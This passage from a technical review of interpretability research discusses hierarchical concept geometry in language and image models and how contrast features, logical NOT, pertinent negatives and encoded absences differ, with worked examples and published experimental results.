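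The changes for the parent contrasts are large partly because they were measured on the same words used to estimate the vectors. Even for two random categories of 100 words each, the direction between their averages would separate those words by √(2 × 2,048/100), or 6.4.

### Right angles as a result of averaging

Real groups produce right angles for another reason. If a parent vector p is the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and p sum to zero, so their dot products with p average zero. If the children also have equal lengths and are equally similar to one another, each dot product is zero. These right angles indicate that the children are evenly arranged around the centre of their group, and they can occur even if the network never computes or uses p. The flat classifier in the four-class example takes activations with these right angles as input but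 never predicts a superclass.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduced the pattern without a language model. They found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between them. They built word vectors from the fitted exponential curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test. The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent differences were again near zero, unlike those for shuffled parents.

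The same theory also predicts the order of the main directions. In a small tree of organisms, the strongest direction has the same sign for all the words, the next separates animals from plants, and the following two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Saxe and colleagues' linear networks learn broad contrasts first for a similar reason.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many WordNet subtrees. Vectors from both Gemma-2B and word2vec, a much simpler method based on word co-occurrence, matched it better than shuffled words did. The result held with and without whitening, so it avoids one of Golechha and colleagues' main objections. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors is real but need not come from a mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

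### Inside the network

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to single-token concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies, such as Osaka being part of Japan, in the intermediate layers of four models. They approximated the model's step from child to parent with a linear map, and inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. They estimated the maps on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

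In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent category 75% of the time, averaged over five subject areas, compared with 39% for a simple average of the children's activation vectors. The test used only facts that the model already answered correctly.

Sakata and colleagues also changed the activations. To make the model treat Paris as part of Germany, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. An intervention succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. Interventions using their directions succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 16% for those using category averages. This is direct evidence that changing a parent direction can change the prediction, though it does not test whether directions are at right angles. It also suggests that a category's average can be a poor guide to the direction that affects the output.

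### The same geometry in image models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured these angles in 19 language models and 25 vision transformers, some trained on class labels and others on captions or on images alone. They represented each category by the average of its members and took parents and children from WordNet. The mean cosines were about 0.72 between child and parent, 0 between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference, and −0.30 between the differences for two siblings. The pattern held at every layer.

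Averaging could again explain much of this pattern. If a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's vectors, the differences obtained by subtracting the parent's vector from each child's will have a mean cosine near zero with the parent, and siblings' differences will tend to point away from each other. For four evenly arranged children, the cosine between any two of these differences is −1/3. Comparing the results with those for shuffled categories, as Park and colleagues did, would help show how much of the pattern depends on meaning.

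In the same study, Shang and colleagues also rotated the activation space of one model to match another's and compared the direction from one category to another, such as from cat to dog. The mean cosine was 0.73 between two vision models and 0.91 between two language models. This result has a clearer baseline, since the corresponding figure for individual inputs was near zero between randomly initialised networks. The directions between categories are therefore similar across trained models, whether or not those directions are orthogonal.

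Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that orthogonality also does not capture an important property of a hierarchy: a category should be more similar to its descendants than to categories on other branches. Suppose the parent is (1, 0, 0), its child is (1, 3, 0), and an unrelated category is (1, 0, 1). The difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent, but the parent has a cosine of only 0.32 with its child and 0.71 with the unrelated category.

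Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured violations, the percentage of categories on other branches that are at least as similar to a parent as its least similar descendants are. They applied the measure to ImageNet photographs and to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The shuffled figures come from randomly rearranging the hierarchy.

| Image vectors | Violations, WordNet | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
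|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| CLIP before training | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP after training | 3.0% | 32.9% |

Raw pixels and the untrained network each have about half as many violations as their own shuffled baselines, so some of the hierarchy is already in the photographs. Training cuts the violations to less than a tenth of the baseline. CLIP's text vectors have many violations before training and few afterward.

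Nguyen and colleagues attribute the change in the text vectors to how people write captions. A photograph of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of photographs of many breeds. They prove a version of this for a simplified model with fixed image vectors. ImageNet's flat labels never use "dog" in this way, so the explanation does not apply to an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

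Some image classifiers have this geometry by design. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) constructs concept vectors so that each ancestor is exactly orthogonal to the differences below it and siblings lie at the corners of a regular simplex. These vectors may help explain a classification, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

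### Concept geometry during training

The CLIP comparison covers only the start and end of training. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) follows concepts across checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. It describes the region a concept occupies by a central direction, an angular width and a range of vector lengths. During CLIP's training, these regions changed throughout the network. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its answers, mostly affected a few concepts at particular layers.

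The regions fit visual concepts loosely. About 94% of new images with a concept fall inside its region, but in most of the image models, nearly as many images without the concept do too. In tests with equal numbers of images with and without the concept, those with it made up only 50% to 55% of the images inside. A shift in such a region may therefore reflect a general change in the activations rather than in one concept. Tang and colleagues also fit each concept separately, so their measurements do not include the angle between a parent and the differences below it. Repeating Park and colleagues' test on real and shuffled categories, with separate 70% samples at each checkpoint, would show when the results for real categories begin to differ from those for shuffled ones.

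## Contrast, negation and absence told apart

The direction from "plant" to "animal" that Park and colleagues added to a language model favours animal words and counts against plant words. Image classifiers have similar features, and researchers describe them in terms of contrast, negation or absence. These words sound interchangeable, but they refer to different conditions:

| Notion | What it applies to | Condition |
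|---|---|---|
| Contrast feature | A unit or direction | Its value rises with evidence for one set of classes and falls with evidence for another |
| Logical NOT | The places in a set of pictures where a unit is most active | Excluding a concept from the unit's description makes the description fit those places better |
| Encoded absence | A unit or direction, for a given input | Adding a concept to the input lowers the activation |
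| Pertinent negative | A whole classifier, for a given input | Making a small addition to the input changes the predicted class |

Encoded absences and pertinent negatives concern what happens when an input changes, but researchers can find contrast features and logical NOTs by comparing activations on unaltered pictures.

### Weighing one set of classes against another

The simplest contrast feature subtracts the evidence for one set of classes from the evidence for another. Its value is zero when a picture contains evidence for neither set, but also when it contains equal evidence for both.

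In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) construct a contrast direction by training a linear probe to separate the activations for examples of two concepts, C and D. The direction is the vector v perpendicular to the probe's boundary. For a new input with activations h, the dot product v · h measures whether the input is closer to C or to D. The method suits related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose separately trained vectors tend to overlap.

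A network can have a direction that separates brown hair from black even if hair colour doesn't affect which class it picks. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that relative vectors like this are most useful for finding which of several concepts matters most, rather than whether a concept matters at all. Kim and colleagues measure a concept's influence on a class by calculating how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move along the concept's vector.

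Single units can also contrast classes. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) describes units that are active for every image in some "positive classes" and inactive for every image in some "negative classes". One such unit is enough to separate the two sets, with an output weight of 1 for each positive class, −1 for each negative class and 0 for the rest. For two of the units, the sets clearly followed WordNet's categories.

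According to the paper, the negative classes inhibit these units, but inactivity alone is weak evidence of inhibition. A wing detector is inactive for trucks because trucks have no wings. Pasting a truck next to a bird might leave the detector as active as before. Such a unit distinguishes birds from trucks across a set of photographs, but it does not encode the absence of trucks.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) finds a unit whose output weights support the digit 3 and count against 9, and another whose output weights support 0 and count against 3. These weights show how each unit affects the logits, but not which strokes lower the unit's own activation.

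A unit can also encode the absence of something without contrasting classes. For example, a blurred photograph may lower a unit's activation even if blur is equally common in every class.

### NOT as part of a unit's label

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe units with logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their test pictures had labels for individual pixels, covering 1,105 concepts such as "water", "blue" and "football field". For each unit, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5% over all the pictures. They then looked for the formula that best matched this region, using the intersection over union (IoU) as the score:

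IoU = pixels in both the active region and the formula's region / pixels in either region

The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best formulas. It extends each with one more concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and again keeps the ten best. Mu and Andreas stopped at formulas with ten concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this shortcut may miss the best formula, but that checking every formula in their setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

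One unit received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Some invented numbers show how NOT improves a score. Suppose a unit's active region has 100 pixels and the pictures contain 200 pixels of water, half of them blue. If the active region includes 75 pixels of non-blue water and 5 of blue water, the scores are

water: 80 / (100 + 200 − 80) = 0.36

water AND NOT blue: 75 / (100 + 100 − 75) = 0.60

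This calculation does not require blue to suppress the unit. A unit that detects algae would get the same formula if algae were common in green water and rare in blue water. Adding blue elsewhere in the picture might not affect the unit. The formula would then contain a logical NOT even though the unit did not encode the absence of blue.

A concept can also suppress a unit without appearing after NOT in the unit's formula. Suppose spaniels strongly suppress a unit that detects setters. If no pixel in the test pictures belongs to both breeds, "setter AND NOT spaniel" covers exactly the same pixels as "setter". The two formulas have the same score, so adding "NOT spaniel" doesn't improve the search result.

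The threshold also hides suppression, because a strongly suppressed unit and a slightly active one both fall below it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the method to several ranges of activation. After a ReLU, however, even the lowest range cannot separate suppressed units from units that received no relevant input.

Formulas still describe units better than single labels do. One unit's single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its ten-concept formula covered various sports grounds but excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. The average score over all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of this increase is automatic, since a search that allows longer formulas can still return short ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had a meaningful formula. Ten of these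 had the form "one thing AND NOT another".

Mu and Andreas also edited some pictures. A unit that responds to non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water blue, several networks predicted "grotto" instead. Recolouring the water removes its original colour as well as adding blue, so this result does not show whether blue suppresses the unit. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. In later tests by Hesse and colleagues, pasting in the concept that follows NOT in a formula lowered activations only slightly more than pasting in a random patch.

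The distinction is easier to test in text. Mu and Andreas also studied a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One unit's formula includes "man" in the first sentence AND NOT "man" in the second. A researcher could add "man" to the second sentence without covering up any other word and check whether the activation falls.

### Additions that change the answer

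A doctor who sees a cough and a fever might diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because the patient has no chills. In medicine, such a missing symptom is called a pertinent negative. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Explanations based on the Missing*. For a classifier, they look for the equivalent, which is the smallest addition to the input that would change the classifier's answer.

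Let x₀ be the input, t its predicted class and δ the addition. Their method minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖²

where f(δ) = max(score of t − highest other score, −κ), with both scores taken after the addition. If κ is 0, f is positive while class t still leads and falls to 0 once another class catches up. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. The last term keeps the result realistic by comparing it with the output of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each term. The method may add to the input but not delete from it.

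A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the picture supports the classifier's current answer. In one example, adding a short line at the top of a handwritten 3 changes the prediction to 5, so the line is a pertinent negative for the 3. Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish this from negative evidence already in the picture, such as a stray curve on a 4 that makes it look less like a 4.

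In the reported results, the additions, called pertinent negatives, changed the predicted class every time on all three datasets. This reveals little about the classifiers, because the method only selects additions that change the class. A more informative test used company invoices that a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. Experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives as suitable explanations. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was a vendor in a high-risk country. The experts' approval shows that the explanations make sense to people, but it does not show which units the network used.

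A feature's absence can be a pertinent negative without any unit encoding that absence. In the earlier example, the logits are 5 for setter and 4 for spaniel. If adding a spaniel's snout raises the spaniel logit to 5.5 and changes nothing else, the prediction becomes "spaniel", although no activation has fallen. If the snout instead lowers the setter logit to 4.5, the setter output encodes the snout's absence, but the prediction is still "setter".

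The meaning of "addition" also depends on the data. An invoice either has a certain property or lacks it, and in pictures of white digits on black, a black pixel means there is no stroke. Hesse and colleagues object that black can be informative in photographs, for instance as the colour of a dog's nose. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value in a colour photograph as the background, but that value may belong to a blue sky or green lawn, which can also be evidence.

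Pertinent negatives are probably most useful for classes that are hard to tell apart. With two breeds of dog, the snout alone may determine which one the classifier picks. But many additions would make a photograph of a microwave look more like an airplane, so listing them would explain little.

### How a unit encodes an absence

Hesse and colleagues define encoded absence by comparing an input x with and without a concept. Let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A unit with activation f encodes the concept's absence in the context of x if

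f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

A unit can meet this condition if it has a negative weight from the concept and a source of positive activation for the concept to reduce. For example:

activation = ReLU(setter cue − 0.8 × spaniel cue)

| Setter cue | Spaniel cue | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |

When the setter cue is present, adding the spaniel cue lowers the activation from 1 to 0.2. Without the setter cue, as in a photograph of a fireboat, the activation is zero with or without the spaniel cue. The unit therefore encodes the absence of spaniels only in pictures that contain something like a setter.

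A bias can also supply the positive activation. ReLU(1 − 0.8 × spaniel cue) gives 1 for a setter, a fireboat or an empty sky, and 0.2 for a spaniel. This unit detects the absence of a spaniel, whatever else the photograph shows. An average over many earlier units has an effect similar to the bias if it stays near 1 for most photographs.

Hesse and colleagues borrow a model of motion detection from the fruit fly that uses another cue as the positive source. Some of the fly's neurons respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in both directions, so the subtraction helps the fly distinguish it from a scene that is only moving to the right. In a small network with hand-set weights of 1 and −1, the output is both a contrast feature and an encoded absence.

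The effect of a concept can reverse with the context. Suppose a unit should be active when exactly one of two cues, a and b, is present. Two earlier units can compute p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the final unit can compute ReLU(p − 2q). Adding b then raises the final activation from 0 to 1 if a is absent, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if a is present. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) use this kind of function in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* to show where inhibition is needed. They argue that inhibition matters mainly when it cancels excitation, because a ReLU discards any further drop below zero.

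In a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, a concept can lower a unit's activation only if some weight between them is negative. But a negative weight may instead cancel interference between features in superposition. For example, a car might excite a setter unit by 0.5 through one path and inhibit it by 0.5 through another. The unit then has an inhibitory connection from cars, although adding a car doesn't change its activation.

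Hamblin and colleagues observed this kind of interference in toy networks trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. This takes 12 hidden units, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number. With 12 units, each input affected only its own output, but with only ten, eight or six, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

Networks that normalise their activations can encode an absence without any negative weights. Suppose a layer divides each activation by the layer's total, and the setter unit contributes 1 to a total of 2, so its normalised activation is 0.5. If a spaniel adds 2 to the activations of other units, the total becomes 4 and the setter unit's normalised activation drops to 0.25. Softmax has the same effect on class probabilities.

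Hesse and colleagues define a concept loosely, as any family of input patterns with a shared effect on a unit, whether or not it has a name. By this definition, almost every unit with negative weights encodes the absence of something. Saying that a unit encodes an absence becomes informative when the concept and the size of the drop in activation are specified. The drop is harder to measure in photographs than in the formula, because adding a snout covers part of the background and removing one leaves a gap to fill. Either change may affect the unit for reasons unrelated to the snout.

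### Directions and negative values

The definition also applies to directions. For a vector v of length 1, Hesse and colleagues define the activation along v as v · z(x), where z(x) is the layer's values before the activation function. The direction encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept lowers this activation. For example, with the setter and spaniel cues as the two coordinates, the direction (1, −0.8), scaled to length 1, has an activation of 0.78 for a setter alone and 0.16 when the spaniel cue is added.

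The condition is much easier to meet for directions. Adding the spaniel raises the activation along the opposite direction, −v, from −0.78 to −0.16. For any concept that changes the layer at all, half of all directions encode its absence, so a researcher needs a separate reason to pick a direction and its sign, such as evidence that the next layer uses it. For a unit followed by a ReLU, the sign is already fixed, since the ReLU passes only positive values.

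Other activation functions keep some or all of the negative values:

| Sum before the function | ReLU | Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01) | Tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.66 | −0.17 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.03 | −1.00 | −0.004 |

With tanh, the unit needs only a negative weight from the spaniel cue, not a source of positive activation. Its activation is 0 without a spaniel and negative with one, and the next layer can use the difference. But the sign no longer shows whether the unit stands for presence or absence, because the next layer could give the unit a negative weight, and its negative values would then count as evidence that a spaniel is present.

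GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in transformers, allows the same mechanism but does not always preserve the order of negative values. As the sum falls from −0.8 to −3, the activation rises from −0.17 to almost zero. A strong spaniel cue can therefore produce a higher activation than a weaker one, which could mislead a researcher who compares activations. Comparing the sums before GELU is applied avoids this problem.

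### "Animal" or "not vehicle"

Suppose a classifier's only classes are cat, dog, car and truck, and each photograph shows one object. Every picture of an animal is then a picture without a vehicle, and the reverse. A unit that is active for exactly the cats and dogs could be an animal detector, or vehicles could be suppressing it. With an animal cue a and a vehicle cue v, three simple units fit these photographs equally well:

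| Photograph | a | v | ReLU(a) | ReLU(1 − v) | ReLU(a − v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car or truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the three units. If the pictures have only image-level labels, "animal" and "NOT vehicle" both get a perfect IoU for all three. Training does not favour any of them either, because swapping one for another would leave every logit and the loss unchanged. The class means are also the same, so clustering and linear probes give the same results for each unit.

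A photograph of a dog in a car distinguishes the animal detector, ReLU(a), from ReLU(a − v) and ReLU(1 − v), because the detector stays at 1 while the vehicle suppresses the other two. The empty beach distinguishes those two, because ReLU(1 − v) is active without an animal and ReLU(a − v) is not. Adding a fifth class, such as trees, would also rule out "not vehicle" as a description of the animal detector, but it would not distinguish ReLU(a) from ReLU(a − v), since both are inactive for trees.

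In a real photograph of a dog in a car, the dog may be small or half hidden behind the door, which would lower the activation of an ordinary animal detector. A better test takes a photograph of a dog, adds a car beside the dog without covering it, and compares the result with adding an object of similar size, such as a shed. If the car lowers the activation much more than the shed does, the unit encodes the absence of cars in that context. In a convolutional network, the dog and the car must both fall within the unit's receptive field, or the car cannot suppress the response to the dog.

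Coarse grouping and exclusion are therefore separate properties, although one feature can have both. In the earlier four-class example, x is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. It groups the classes because siblings have the same value, and it is a contrast feature because the two superclasses have opposite values. How the network computes x determines whether vehicles lower it or only lack what raises it.

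A unit can also take its positive input from a coarse feature and use a negative weight to exclude a finer class. The unit ReLU(dog cue − 0.8 × spaniel cue) gives 1 for a setter, 0.2 for a spaniel and 0 for a fireboat. The dog cue separates both breeds from the fireboat, and the negative weight separates the breeds from each other. On this unit alone, the spaniel's value is closer to the fireboat's than to the setter's, so exclusion between sibling classes can weaken the grouping that the dog cue produces.

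In the four-class example, suppose the y and z values that separate siblings rise from ±0.5 to ±√2 (about ±1.41) while x stays the same. Every pair of classes is then 2.83 apart, so the distances no longer show any groups, as in neural collapse, but x still separates animals from vehicles as clearly as before.

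## Tests for absence in trained classifiers

Some of the clearest early evidence that units encode absences comes from text classifiers, where a researcher can replace one word without changing the rest of the input.

### Words that cancel a phrase

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studies small networks that label reviews as positive or negative. The network receives each word as a list of 50 numbers. A filter, which is the equivalent of a unit here, slides along the review and scores every run of two, three or four words. It has separate weights for each position, or slot, in the run, and adds the slot scores to get the phrase's score. The network keeps each filter's highest score in the review, applies a ReLU and passes the results to the final layer.

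The top phrases in real reviews of electronics scored about 30% less than the best phrases one could assemble by picking the highest-scoring word for each slot. One possible reason was that some slots exclude words instead of detecting them. To check, Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring phrases and searched for low-scoring ones that differed by a single word. These examples come from one filter:

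| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| is no good | 2.30 | −1.88 | 2.80 | 3.22 |
| is only good | 2.30 | −2.82 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |

Replacing "surprisingly" with "not" lowers the total by 7.72. Of this, 4.32 is the lost support from "surprisingly" and 3.40 is the penalty for "not". Only the penalty is evidence of an encoded absence. To separate the two, Jacovi and colleagues give each filter a threshold, the lowest score above which the network's answer agrees with the filter at least 75% of the time. They look for phrases that would pass the threshold without their negative slot scores but fail with them.

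Since the score is a sum, these penalties are exact, but they don't always reach the final layer. The network keeps only each filter's highest score, so adding "not" to a phrase lowers the filter's activation for the review only if no other phrase scores as high as that one did without it.

A filter with random weights would also give negative scores to about half of all words. The result is informative because this filter responds to praise and the words it penalises include "not", "no" and "only". Jacovi and colleagues conclude that filters sometimes work this way, but they don't count how many do.

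### Digits recognised from missing features

Milošević and Racković (2019), in *Classification Based on Missing Features in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on the absence of features. Their motivating example is the digit 5, which lacks both the loop found in 0, 6, 8 and 9 and the sharp corner found in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. They trained a network normally for ten epochs, froze its convolutional layers and replaced each activation h of the last convolutional layer with 1 − h. Then they reset the later layers and trained them for ten more epochs on the inverted activations.

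This hybrid network labelled 99.18% of the test digits correctly, against 99.13% for an ordinary network. The differences were larger on digits with parts cut away, which neither network had seen in training:

| Part removed | Ordinary network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| Left half | 57.5% | 60.5% |
| Two diagonal quarters | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Three small squares | 40.7% | 41.2% |

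The inversion does not let the network compute anything new. The next layer receives 1 − h and computes w · (1 − h) + b, which equals −w · h plus a constant, so an ordinary network with weights of −w and a different bias gives the same result. But the inversion changes where training starts and how large the next layer's inputs are, and either could explain the differences in accuracy.

The gains also depend on the training procedure. When Milošević and Racković kept the inversion in place from the start of training, accuracy on digits with three squares missing fell to 34.6%, below the ordinary network's. Their experiment shows that a classifier can learn from inverted activations, but not that ordinary training produces units that encode absences.

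### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Hamblin and colleagues looked for inhibition in InceptionV1, a classifier trained in the ordinary way. For each image, they multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the derivative of a later unit with respect to that activation, to estimate how much the activation contributes to the unit. Let E⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions and E⁻ the total magnitude of the negative ones. Then E⁺ − E⁻ is approximately the unit's value before ReLU. The approximation works well between hidden layers but poorly when the contributions come from individual pixels.

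In a maximally tense image, E⁺ and E⁻ are both large and nearly cancel. If E⁺ is 5 and E⁻ is 5.2, the unit's value is −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero. A patch of plain sky, with both sums near zero, gives almost the same activation. But without its negative contributions, the tense image would activate the unit strongly.

One of the examined units detects curves. Some of its tense images are easy to understand because they contain a curve at the preferred angle and, elsewhere, a second curve at an angle that inhibits the unit. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, and it is much harder to tell what causes each.

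In deeper layers, an image that is tense for one unit tends to be tense for many. In a sample of 20 features, certain photographs of a single dog face, bird or emergency vehicle were among the 100 images with the largest contributions for at least 15 of the features. Hamblin and colleagues suspect that superposition causes this overlap, in which case the inhibition may only cancel interference. Strong inhibition by dog faces is therefore weak evidence that a unit serves to exclude dogs.

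### Why standard explanations miss an absent concept

Researchers often explain a prediction with an attribution map, which colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to an output. They often explain a unit by looking for the pictures that activate it most. Both methods can completely miss an absence that the network encodes.

The unit in the earlier example computes ReLU(setter cue − 0.8 × spaniel cue). In a photograph of a setter, the setter cue is 1 and the spaniel cue is 0, so the spaniel term contributes nothing. The map highlights the setter's snout and feet. It cannot highlight a spaniel's snout, because no pixels show one. The picture that activates the unit most also shows a setter and no spaniel. A plain setter detector, ReLU(setter cue), would give the same map and the same picture.

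Hesse and colleagues propose a remedy for each method. The first, non-target attribution, computes the attribution map for one class on images of other classes. On a photograph of a spaniel, the spaniel cue contributes −0.8 to the setter unit, so the map shows the snout as negative evidence. The second searches for images that minimise the unit's value before ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations are not new. Some adversarial attacks compute the gradient for a wrong class, and earlier work on feature visualisation also minimised the activations of units. They add an interpretation of the results as evidence about absence, and experiments that test it.

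Images that minimise a unit can be difficult to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six images that strongly activate a feature, then asked them to pick the images that activate it most and least from a set of nine. People could find the most activating image in early, middle and late layers, but they were significantly better at finding the least activating one in the first layer than in the other two. In that layer, the images that minimise a feature look roughly like those that maximise it with the colours reversed, while in late layers the two sets seem unrelated. A researcher therefore has to search for an encoded absence, because the images that activate a unit reveal little about what suppresses it.

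### A network that detects a missing green pixel

Hesse and colleagues first tried the remedies on a network small enough to check by hand. It classifies black images of 32 by 32 pixels that contain 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half the images also contain one green pixel and belong to class 1, and the rest belong to class 2. The network has two layers with two channels each. A channel is a unit that the network applies at every position in the image. After the second layer, the network averages each channel over the image to get one output per class.

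Training produced one channel that responds to red and blue and another that responds to green. The class 2 output encodes the absence of green. It has a positive weight from the first channel and a negative weight from the second, so it is positive when green is missing and negative when green is present. When the researchers added a green pixel to images of class 2, the average output fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

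The ordinary attribution map for a class 2 image highlights the red and blue pixels, and the patch that most activates the class 2 output contains the same two colors. Neither includes green. Non-target attribution, applied to a class 1 image, marks the green pixel as negative evidence for class 2, and the patch that least activates the class 2 output contains green.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual explanation, which finds patches that change the network's answer when swapped between two images. It correctly identified the green pixel but could not show whether the network used the presence of green as evidence for class 1, its absence as evidence for class 2, or both.

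The class 1 output has the opposite weights, so green raises it and red and blue lower it. By the same definition, it encodes the absence of red, although red carries no information about the class. This is probably because the network has no biases. If an image contains no green, only the other pixels can move the outputs away from zero, so they have to substitute for a bias. A network can therefore encode a concept's absence because it needs a constant, even if the concept is uninformative.

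This example shows that training can produce a unit that encodes an absence, in a task where one class differs from the other only by lacking something. The researchers trained the network five times and kept the best run, because training did not always succeed. The example provides little evidence of how common such units are in classifiers of ordinary photographs.

### Patches pasted into ImageNet photographs

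For a more realistic test, Hesse and colleagues used three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They worked with the last layer before the classifier and treated each channel separately:

1. Find the 100 validation images that activate the channel most.
2. Slide a window of 48 by 48 pixels over the validation images, and keep the eight patches with the lowest activation for this channel.
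3. Paste one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 images.
4. Measure the channel's average activation again, and compare it with the result for other kinds of patch.

Random patches are the main control. Like the other patches, they cover part of the image and have unnatural edges, so they show how much the activation falls for those reasons alone. The researchers also pasted in the channel's most activating patches and, for the two convolutional networks, patches based on the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas. For each formula with a NOT, the patch shows the concept the formula excludes.

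| Network | No patch | Random | Least activating | Most activating | Random, only channels with a NOT | Logical NOT, same channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 | 2.53 | 2.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

In VGG19, random patches lower the average activation by 10%, and the least activating patches lower it by 68%. The figures for ResNet-50 are 11% and 83%. The logical-NOT patches have almost no more effect than random patches on the same channels. This is expected because the search for formulas does not test for suppression.

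The pattern holds for other patch sizes. In VGG19, the least activating patches lower the average to 2.14 when they are 32 pixels wide, compared with 2.84 for random patches. When the patches are 64 pixels wide, the averages are −0.38 and 2.41. Results are similar with the top 50 or 200 images instead of 100.

Hesse and colleagues then counted the channels in which the least activating patches and random patches had significantly different effects, and found all 512 in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. They conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. But a significant difference may be small, and these counts don't measure its size in individual channels.

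They also repeated the test in earlier parts of ResNet-50:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | No patch | Random | Least activating | Further drop below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 81% |

The effect is strong in the first and last stages and much weaker between them. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of simple patterns is useful early on, that the middle stages mostly build features from what is present, and that the absence of complex features matters near the output. This explanation is a guess. The measurements also leave out part of the computation, because they come from the end of each block's convolutions, before the network adds the values that bypass the block.

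### A lower average without suppression

The least activating patches could lower a channel's average without affecting its response to the object in the photograph. Suppose a channel has a grid of 49 positions. Nine cover a dog and have a value of 4, and the rest are 0, so the average is 36/49, or 0.73. A patch in the corner then changes four of the zeros to −5. The average falls to 16/49, or 0.33, although the nine positions on the dog are still at 4.

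In this example, a ReLU would turn the four negative values into zeros and restore the average to 0.73. Hesse and colleagues measure activations before ReLU, so some of their averages are negative. ReLU may remove some of the drop they report before it reaches the classifier. In ResNet-50, a negative value can still matter if it cancels a positive value that bypasses the block. Measuring the average after ReLU, or only over the positions that cover the object, would show how much suppression remains.

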